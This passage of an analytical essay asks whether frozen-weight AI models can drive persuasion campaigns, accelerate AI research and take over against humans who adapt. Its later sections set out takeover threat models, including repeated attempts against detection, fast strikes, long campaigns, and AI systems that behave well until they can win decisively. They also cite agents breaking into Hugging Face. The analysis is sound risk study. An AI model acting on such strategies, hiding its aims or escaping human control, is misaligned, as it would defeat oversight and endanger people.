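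Foreign operations had mixed success. OpenAI reported in October that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories, some of which were published by real news outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). This helped the operatives reach more people, because the outlets already had readers. The operation worked until OpenAI noticed it, even though the model did not learn. Defenders may be less alert in future because cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry is weakening, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*).

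### When would persuasion itself be the catastrophe?

For persuasion to be catastrophic in itself, a large number of people would have to act on what they had been told, with great harm to themselves or others, before anyone could talk them out of it, and the result would have to be hard to reverse. Mass violence would qualify. So might the extreme case that Schroeder and colleagues describe, in which manufactured doubt about courts and electoral commissions leads citizens to accept emergency rule. A false story that decides a close election does serious harm, but a country can usually vote again. If a chatbot talks a laboratory worker into handing over a virus, persuasion is only one step toward a catastrophe caused by the virus.

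In 1994, the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsi during a genocide in which more than half a million people died. A broadcast can't adjust to each listener, so a persuader evidently doesn't need to learn from individual conversations to contribute to mass killing. But RTLM operated alongside a government and militias that organised the killing, and the broadcasts alone would probably not have been enough. The AI experiments measured people's opinions on ordinary policies and whether they would give a signature or money from a £1 bonus, so they offer little guidance on whether a model could persuade thousands of people to commit violence.

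The most worrying persuader would probably not be a covert swarm. A company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people every day already has the audience that campaigns lack, and it can see how users respond over months. If its model learned on the job, it could discover what changes minds without anyone having decided to look. But the company could get much of the same result by retraining a frozen model every few months. The newer GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than the older one, whether or not OpenAI intended it. (A ruling group that controlled such an assistant would have other means of keeping power as well.)

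### Applying the five questions

Most of the knowledge needed to sway opinion on a mass scale is in the training data, although knowledge of how to influence one person over many months may not be. Campaign staff can learn in the model's place, and so can developers between releases. Failed attempts have almost no consequences for the operator, but success is hard to recognise, which limits how much either people or models can learn. Audiences grow wary, and platforms and rival campaigns respond, though usually slowly enough for an operator to change the prompts. Notes can record the history of a relationship or a persona, so the model does not have to learn it.

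Freezing a model's weights does little to prevent it from persuading people, and a model that learned on the job would still have to find an audience. Learning might matter more in a long relationship between a user and a trusted assistant, where the assistant already has an audience.

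## Could frozen models greatly accelerate AI research?

AI researchers can often test a new training method by running it and measuring the result, whereas someone who runs a propaganda campaign may never find out whether it changed anybody's mind. AI research also happens almost entirely on computers, and much of it is writing code, which is what current models do best. The leading developers are trying to automate as much of this research as they can.

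Faster AI research is dangerous indirectly, because it would bring the other threats sooner and leave less time to prepare defences, test new models or pass laws. In the extreme case, AI systems would improve AI so quickly that a company went from today's models to superintelligence in a year or two, while governments were still reacting to the first steps. AI building better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI is working towards it, but wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely.

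### From choosing a question to judging the answer

Suppose a researcher suspects that models learn more from textbooks when the textbooks come late in training. She has to decide whether the idea is worth a week of her time and a share of the company's chips. Then she designs an experiment that separates the effect of the order from the effect of the textbooks, writes the code, starts the training run and watches it for faults. Finally, she reads the results and judges whether a small gain in a small model would also appear in a model a thousand times larger.

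Writing the code depends least on accumulated experience, because the training data contains a huge amount of code and tests reveal many mistakes. Running the experiment takes more knowledge of local details, such as the quirks of the company's computers, but an agent can read the logs and manuals. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team stopped holding them.

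Published papers describe standard experimental designs, but researchers often learn from their own mistakes which shortcuts give misleading results. Experience matters most in choosing questions and judging the answers. Researchers call this ability research taste, and they develop it over years of trying ideas and seeing which ones work.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. This doesn't prove that agents plan badly, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do the interesting work themselves. But in interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says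 agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### How long a task can a model finish?

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates the human time for each task and then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the chance of success is

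1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. A model still fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its horizon, so this doesn't mean it can be left alone for 27 hours.

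The exact horizons are uncertain because very long tasks are scarce and METR sometimes has to guess how long a person would take. In March, for example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That same month, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

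Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that a 30-minute task is hardly any harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason to discount part of the early growth, but not the growth since.

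A more serious limitation is that the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers METR can check. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on such tasks, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR therefore added some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

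OpenAI has measured how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

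These are real tasks, with vague instructions and a company's own tangled software. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so success rates could have risen because the agents improved or because researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. If researchers instead began handing over harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

The OpenAI figures imply much shorter horizons than METR's. A curve of METR's type drawn through 46% success at about three hours and 35% at about six gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons more carefully. It finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasters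 predicted.

Naam is right that success on tidy tasks exaggerates what models can do in an ordinary working day, but his 80% standard is harsh for messy work. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to do, no model can reach 80%, however short the tasks are. An agent that fails half the time can also still save a researcher a lot of effort if she can spot the failures quickly.

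### What happens to the work that AI can't do

Automating most of the work does not speed up the whole by as much as one might expect. If a share *a* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with human work in place of the part that has to happen in sequence. If 80% of the work goes ten times as fast, the whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. If that 80% took no time at all, the whole would still go only five times as fast.

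In the example, the 20% of the work that nobody has automated ends up taking 71% of the time. OpenAI similarly expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. But raising the automated share from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the overall speedup, from 3.6 to 6.9 times, and automating everything raises it to ten times. Research could therefore speed up only moderately for years and then very sharply.

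The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work. In practice, when code takes less effort to write, researchers also run experiments that weren't worth the trouble before. These are useful, but probably less so than the experiments they would have run anyway. People also have to supervise the agents. Over six months of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention. Checking the results can take even longer. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

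### Has research sped up already?

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic's index of its own research and development. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though this wasn't a controlled experiment. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Mowshowitz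 writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace changed only once, in a single jump with the release of Mythos. The steady acceleration appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the quality of the software. If each normally accounts for half of progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software accounts for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.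 Cotra allows for software improving two to three times as fast.

Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour *L* and experimental computing power *K* matter equally, so research output is proportional to √(*LK*). With *K* fixed, tripling output requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Cotra raises her guess to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

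A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the 26% figure. Even if the work that Claude led took no human time, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. A speed-up that large is still possible, because Claude can help with work it doesn't lead and may have improved since August.

A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller effect. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. A team that loses 40% of its people can do as much as before if each remaining person becomes 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. In Cotra's model, the answer about computing power implies a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI's agents may have been less useful than Anthropic's. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 10 casts some doubt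 on whether AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration.

### How a research programme learns

The OpenAI researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and credited them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. OpenAI could build those insights into the next model without Codex having to remember them, and that model can now help with the one after it.

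A frozen model doesn't need to learn if its work goes into a successor. The research programme keeps what it learns in its staff, code, experiment records and each new set of weights, so it can keep improving even if none of its models improves after release. In the other threats, a person or a later model has to make up for the learning a frozen model can't do, whereas the purpose of AI research is already to produce that later model.

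The main disadvantage of frozen models is delay. If a developer releases a model every three months, an agent may repeat a mistake for most of that time unless somebody writes it down. Some lessons may also be lost, because a successor inherits only what reaches its training data, its training methods or the notes it can read. But research taste might be easier to pass on than it seems. A large developer has records of thousands of experiments, each pairing an idea with its result, and could train the next model to predict from the idea alone whether an experiment will work.

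### Would progress speed itself up?

Some researchers worry about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without additional chips. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies this possibility, describes the feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

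Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Models of it usually express this with a parameter, *r*, which is the number of times the software doubles in quality when the cumulative research effort doubles. Quality here means how much AI labour a fixed set of chips can supply. Each doubling of quality then takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. But if AI does all the research, each doubling also leaves twice as much labour to do it with. The next doubling therefore takes

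2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster until the software approaches some physical limit. If *r* is below 1, they slow down.

Fixed computing power makes acceleration harder. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the labour raises the research effort by a factor of only √2. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1/2</sup> times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

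| *r* | Research needed for the next doubling | Time needed, if only labour matters | Time needed, if labour and computing power matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times the last | 2 times the last | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | the same |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 0.6 times | 0.9 times |

The estimates in the last column may be too pessimistic, since better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. They may also be too optimistic if, as some economists think, labour can barely substitute for computing power. A million more AI researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for chips.

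Davidson thinks the evidence from Anthropic rules out the strictest versions of this view, because progress there roughly doubled when labour growth accelerated but growth in computing power didn't. His argument relies on METR's judgement that AI labour was the main cause. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a limit later, especially if the benefits of many important algorithms appear only in very large training runs. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no sign of such a limit at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't assess it.

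An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules cut the computing power for one class of experiments on Astra models by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so if more agents had produced more ideas, some of those ideas would have had to wait too.

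Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he used to, but says it "still could go either way". He says full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and he doesn't think society could handle that.

### Could frozen models invent continual learning?

Daniel Kokotajlo relied on a version of this argument when he put the arrival of continual learning about four years earlier than Dwarkesh Patel did. He expected superhuman coders by about early 2028. They would speed up the search for better algorithms, which would lead to the full automation of AI research. An advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 would then come later in 2028.

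If continual learning is *n* years of ordinary research away and research goes *k* times as fast, it arrives in *n*/*k* years. Kokotajlo's dates require about four years of research to fit into less than one, so research would have to go more than four times as fast. The doubling that METR reported would turn four years into two. That is slower than he predicted, but still too soon for frozen weights to count as long-term protection.

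Patel doubted that AI without a child's ability to learn could make this discovery. But inventors don't need to have the abilities they build into their machines. For example, programmers have built chess computers that could beat them. Ryan Greenblatt expected developers to automate AI research fully before AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best humans.

Patel would have a stronger case if the discovery required a long chain of new concepts, each building on the last. Steven Byrnes's argument about the limited depth of a single pass through a network implies that a frozen model would struggle with such a chain. But a developer could retrain the model on each new concept before it attempted the next.

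Slow experiments may be a bigger obstacle. Researchers can test many ideas on small models in hours, and an automated search such as AlphaEvolve's works well when ideas can be scored quickly. But to find out whether a system gets better at a job over six months, researchers may have to watch it for six months. Simulated jobs would be quicker, but a system could easily get better at the simulation without getting better at the real job.

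### Good at tests, bad at everything else?

Tom Reed turns this last problem into a general objection in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim at it. Reed accepts that AI will automate AI research, but argues that a data centre full of automated researchers could not then quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. His reason is that an AI gets good at what it can practise, and most work leaves no record to practise on.

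Programming is the exception because the code that programmers share on GitHub is the work itself. For most other jobs, the training data contains descriptions of the work and advice about it, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. As Reed notes, no archive like GitHub exists for fundraising, knife fights or talks with the Houthis, so a model that learned more from each example would still lack examples in those areas.

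Reed argues that simulation doesn't solve the problem because the automated researchers couldn't tell whether the simulated skill was real. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. In business and politics, success also depends on what millions of people want, which they reveal only by their choices. He thinks the same problem applies to continual learning because researchers can't compare two learning algorithms without testing them on a varied set of real problems.

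Much of this is persuasive, and it fits METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against it, because the model had to work out the games from scratch. However, those games gave the quick feedback that Reed says most work lacks.

Even if Reed is entirely right, his argument is reassuring about only some of the threats. Like AI research, cyberattack and mathematics have plenty of code, experiments and scores. Automated research could therefore produce a model that is extraordinary at breaking into networks but mediocre at running a company. Developers also sell their models to businesses all over the world, and some of them can collect the missing practice data from their customers, as Cursor did when it trained its coding model on users' reactions. Reed himself expects superintelligence to arrive by this slower route, so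 he disputes only how soon it will come.

### The five questions for AI research

Most of the knowledge that AI research requires is in the training data or a developer's own files. The main exception is research taste. Staff can do the learning, and so can successor models, which the research directly helps produce. Small experiments, unlike large training runs, are cheap and easy to score. No opponent changes the problem in response to progress. Records and retraining can preserve much of the experience from earlier projects, though perhaps not a senior researcher's judgement.

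Frozen weights therefore do little to prevent models from speeding up AI research, and the pace has probably already increased at one leading developer. Whether it increases explosively depends more on computing power, research taste and how soon good ideas run out than on whether the weights are frozen. Developers are also trying to build models that learn on the job, so faster research could shorten how long models stay frozen.

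## Could a frozen AI take over against humans who adapt?

An AI attempting a takeover, unlike one doing AI research, would have human opponents. If AI systems tried to gain permanent control, people would study what the systems had done, block the methods that had worked and look for weaknesses. A frozen model would have to respond with only the skills it started with, so sceptics have a stronger case here than on any other threat. Nobody has seen an AI attempt to take over the world, and the closest evidence on how well fixed skills work against opponents who learn comes from games.

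### StarCraft and the missing rematches

Yarrow Bouchard's main example in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* is AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft. She predicts that AlphaStar would have the advantage over a human professional in five games played in one sitting, but that the professional would have the advantage in a hundred games played over a month.

Nobody has played those hundred games. In DeepMind's main test, the final version of AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against strong players online, which put it above 99.8% of ranked players. But it played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this did not directly measure whether repeated play would expose its weaknesses. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players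 at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, some players identified the accounts, and DeepMind then began switching them. With so few games, hardly anyone could have faced the final version often enough to study it. The story that top players learned to beat AlphaStar may be true, but this test can't confirm it.

AlphaStar's matches against the professionals TLO and MaNa are also ambiguous. It beat each of them five times in December 2018. MaNa then won a live game in January by exploiting an obvious flaw in how the program managed its army. But Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, points out that the two men faced 11 different versions of the program in 11 games. The version that lost had half as much training as those that had beaten MaNa, and it had to move a camera around the map as people do. Korzekwa suspects that these handicaps mattered more than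 anything MaNa had learned. According to The Escapist, the professionals often spotted a weakness too late to use it, and felt they could have won a rematch against the same version.

A weaker program provides a clearer case. *TStarBots* (2018) describes a bot that defeated all of StarCraft II's built-in opponents, usually with an early rush of cheap units. Once a human player worked out that the bot preferred this opening, it lost consistently.

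### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go provides much stronger evidence. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy. Amateurs could beat this attacker, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More computing time per move helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of the time when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour.

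People can use the same trick. A Go expert on the research team learned it by studying the attacker's play and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine free stones, a lead that would normally make a human professional almost unbeatable. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the trick as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

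KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. The original attacker then won hardly any games, but after further training it won 47% against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs. They trained a new attacker against each repaired program, which could examine 65,536 positions per move:

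| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| More training on positions that had fooled KataGo | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Retraining did help. In the nine-round experiment, each new version quickly learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time. But the last attacker used only about a quarter as much computing power as the program it was attacking, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring trick. A human player could easily have handled these variations. Among other remedies, Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while opponents are still learning to exploit it, which would amount to learning on the job.

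But these experiments suggest that people may be slow to find such a flaw. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their program found it. The program could practise against a copy of KataGo as often as necessary, at no risk. People fighting a frozen AI might be able to do the same if they had a copy of its weights, but they would need time to search for a flaw.

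### Fixed strategies that nobody could exploit

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days to find out whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned are excluded. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once. But players had little time to study the program, and they could use only 17 of the game's 117 characters, which limited how much they could surprise it.

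The poker program Pluribus faced professionals for longer. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that it won money over 10,000 hands, played across 12 days against 15 professionals who took turns. Pluribus never changed its strategy in response to an opponent's habits. Noam Brown, one of its creators, said in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that the professionals had found no effective way to adapt to it.

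Game theory helps explain this. Someone who plays rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent, however long that opponent studies them. Every finite two-player game has an equally safe strategy if one side's gain is the other's loss and the rules favour neither side. Brown and Sandholm (2019) note that this guarantee does not cover six-player poker, but Pluribus won anyway.

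Thinking during a game can also partly make up for a frozen AI's inability to learn. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), two leading players of the board game Diplomacy looked for weaknesses they could exploit in several bots. Each human played alone against six copies of a bot, so the break-even score was 14.3%. The humans averaged 39.1% against an older bot and 22.5% against an improved one, but only 5.7% against a version that also searched for good moves during play.

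So a program that doesn't learn isn't necessarily easy to exploit. Its opponents have to find a blind spot and then get another chance to play.

### From the board to the world

AI systems capable of attempting a takeover would probably have blind spots too. If researchers can't remove them from a superhuman program in a game with simple, fixed rules, they will probably find it harder in politics or war. An AI also couldn't rely on the kind of guarantee that protects a perfect poker strategy, because no rulebook lists everything people might do. They can disconnect a power line, pass a law or form an alliance that the AI never considered.

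On the other hand, an agent built on a language model can read an account of how it lost, which KataGo couldn't do. If its notes warned it about rings of stones, it might avoid the next one. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, so today's frozen models are much more adaptable than the programs in the Go and StarCraft experiments.

The most important difference between a Go game and a takeover is that players can try again after losing a game. The people who attacked the Go program KataGo could lose thousands of games while looking for its weakness. Humanity could survive many failed takeover attempts, but by definition it could not reverse a successful one. Adaptation therefore protects people only if the early attempts fail and people notice them.

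### What each failed attempt costs

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of ending the campaign, because people detect it and shut the AI down. Otherwise the AI can try again under the same conditions. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and ends the campaign with probability *d*, the chance of eventual success, *S*, satisfies

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*S*,

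which gives *S* = *p*/(*p* + *d*). In this case that is 1/6, or about 17%. Without detection, the AI would almost certainly succeed if it could keep trying forever.

Several separate campaigns would be more likely to produce a success than one. If ten campaigns each had an independent 1 in 6 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 84%. But campaigns that used copies of the same model would not be independent, because people who caught one would know what to look for in the others.

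Now suppose that detection never ends the campaign, but defenders learn enough from each attempt to cut the next one's chance of success by a tenth. The chances are 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. Over an unlimited number of attempts they add up to 10%, and the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is slightly lower, about 9.5%. The first seven attempts account for more than half of this. If each attempt also carried the 5% risk of ending the campaign, the probability would fall to about 7%.

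An AI that learned could counteract this decline. If each attempt made it 5% more likely to succeed on the next, before allowing for the defenders' improvements, its total chance of success would rise from 9.5% to about 17%. If it improved by a little over 11% each time, it would cancel out the defenders' progress and eventually succeed.

Speed can have the same effect as learning. If a frozen AI makes ten attempts in the time defenders take to cut its chance per attempt by a tenth, its total chance of success rises to about 63%. The calculation also assumes a low initial chance of success. If the first attempt has a 50% chance, what defenders learn afterwards may hardly matter.

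### A strike too fast to answer

A fast strike would be over before people could organise a response. The AI would make only one attempt, so it wouldn't need to learn between attempts. It would still have to deal with surprises, but an operation lasting hours or days may fit in a context window. A frozen model could therefore carry out such a strike in principle, if it were capable enough from the start.

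Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would be able to take over. They compare it to a strong chess program, which an amateur can expect to win without being able to predict its moves. They also argue that people can't use trial and error to make such an AI safe, because nobody would survive the first serious error. Neither the humans nor the AI would get to learn from a fast strike.

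The chess comparison is weaker for a frozen model than for superintelligence in general. A chess program becomes strong by playing itself millions of times under exact rules, but nobody has an accurate simulator of the world's governments, armies and power grids. An AI could rehearse parts of a strike, such as breaking into a copy of a network, but not how everyone would react. The book's illustrative story is about an AI with a human-like long-term memory, so it doesn't show what an AI could do without one.

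Critics of the book reply that AI usually takes years, sometimes decades, to go from first being able to do a task to far outperforming people at it. If takeover is similar, clumsy attempts should come first and give people time to prepare. That is plausible for a plan that requires many skills, but less reassuring for any single skill, as OpenAI's rapid progress on the Zero Energy cyber range showed.

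To take over, the AI must also stay in control after the strike. As Noah Smith points out, AI still needs people to do the physical work that keeps it running, so an AI that killed or disabled most of humanity would soon stop working. It would need robots or willing people to do that work. The sceptic's best answer to the fast strike is therefore that current models lack the necessary capabilities and physical means. Frozen weights matter mainly if nobody can train a model to the necessary level in advance.

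### A long campaign

In a long campaign, people would know they were fighting and would have months or years to respond. The AI might hold some computers and have human supporters, while governments searched for its copies and changed their methods. The sceptical argument is strongest for this kind of takeover.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argues that AI could win by numbers alone, without being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that the developer of the first human-level AI could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers, do research and recruit human allies. Karnofsky compares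 them to an enormous population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

But his estimate assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely, including learning from experience, the ability sceptics say is missing. Hundreds of millions of frozen copies would be less formidable than the same number of people because they would share blind spots. If somebody found an equivalent of the ring trick, it might work on all of them.

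The AI side could try to make up for this with shared notes, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Notes work well for facts, such as which routes defenders have closed. They are less likely to correct a blind spot, because the model has to understand what went wrong before it can write a useful note. KataGo, for example, was confident that it was winning until almost the end.

Large numbers of AIs can also try many approaches to find one that works. This helps most when they make many attempts before defenders can respond to any of them. Once defenders can respond, they also learn from each failed attempt.

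Control of training would matter much more. If the AI side could train new models on its defeats, it could improve over the campaign even though each model stayed frozen. The updates might be quick, judging by Cursor's five-hour cycle. However, training a leading model from scratch requires large data centres and a lot of electricity, which would be hard to protect in an open conflict. Retraining also might not remove the weaknesses. After nine rounds of it, KataGo still lost 42% of its games to the last attacker.

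### Do people adapt fast enough?

The sceptical argument assumes that people learn quickly and act on what they learn. Individuals often do. AISI's staff, for example, stopped their test agents within an hour. But OpenAI's staff let the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in continue after an early alert.

Large institutions can be even slower to respond, as hospitals were in installing the fix for WannaCry. In a takeover, governments would also have to agree on what was happening and who should act. Shutting down data centres would be very disruptive if businesses and hospitals depended on them, and the evidence of a takeover might be unclear at the time when shutting them down was easiest.

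The comparison with KataGo can also be reversed, because human procedures that stay the same for years, such as how a bank approves payments or how a ministry verifies orders, are a little like frozen programs. AI agents could search them for weaknesses as the Go attacker searched KataGo, and people might fix one weakness but leave a similar one open. The agents would have a harder job than the Go attacker, because they couldn't practise against an exact copy of a government.

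People would probably use AI to speed up their response, as Hugging Face's staff did, but this works only if that AI is on their side. Karnofsky suggests that rival AI systems might cooperate against people rather than keep one another in check. He assumes this cooperation for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to later essays. If AI systems did not cooperate in this way, people with trustworthy AI could adapt much faster than people alone, and a frozen AI would have a considerably worse chance of taking over.

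### A takeover that nobody opposes

AI systems might not have to fight if they already ran most of what mattered. In the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely by default, people create huge numbers of AI systems because they are profitable, then give them growing control over companies, vehicles, robots and weapons. The systems behave well until they can win decisively. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people don't rise up until they see a real opportunity. Any earlier incidents are not serious enough to make the world stop using AI.

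This kind of takeover requires much less learning on the job. Until the last moment, the systems only have to do the work people gave them. Nobody is on guard against them, so they don't have to outlast an opponent. People may already depend on the systems for electricity, communications and defence by the time they try to resist.

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commentator on AI risk, applies this argument to models without continual learning. He thinks that generally capable AI built from language models and reinforcement learning would be in an excellent position to take over, possibly without much violence. He thinks it could probably also drive an industrial explosion that built more than 400 terawatts of data centres by 2050 (over 100 times the world's average electricity output today), and that the opportunity for a takeover would come before the most extreme growth.

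Nesov states this briefly and doesn't show how such models would acquire all the necessary skills. He also assumes that an AI can be generally capable without learning on the job, which Bouchard denies. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that frozen models make poor employees because they never improve, companies may be reluctant to put them in charge of anything important.

That reluctance may not last, because developers can retrain models for particular jobs and an organisation may accept a mediocre AI manager that costs almost nothing. An AI also doesn't have to be good at every job to hold a dangerous amount of power. Controlling a country's electricity grid, payments and weapons might be enough, and a developer could justify a lot of special training for those systems.

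One advantage Nesov sees in models that can't learn continually is that people might be able to keep them relatively well aligned with human aims, even during very rapid industrial growth. Freezing would then reduce the risk by making the models' aims less likely to change after testing, not by making the models incapable of a takeover. But if testing missed a harmful aim, freezing would preserve that aim too.

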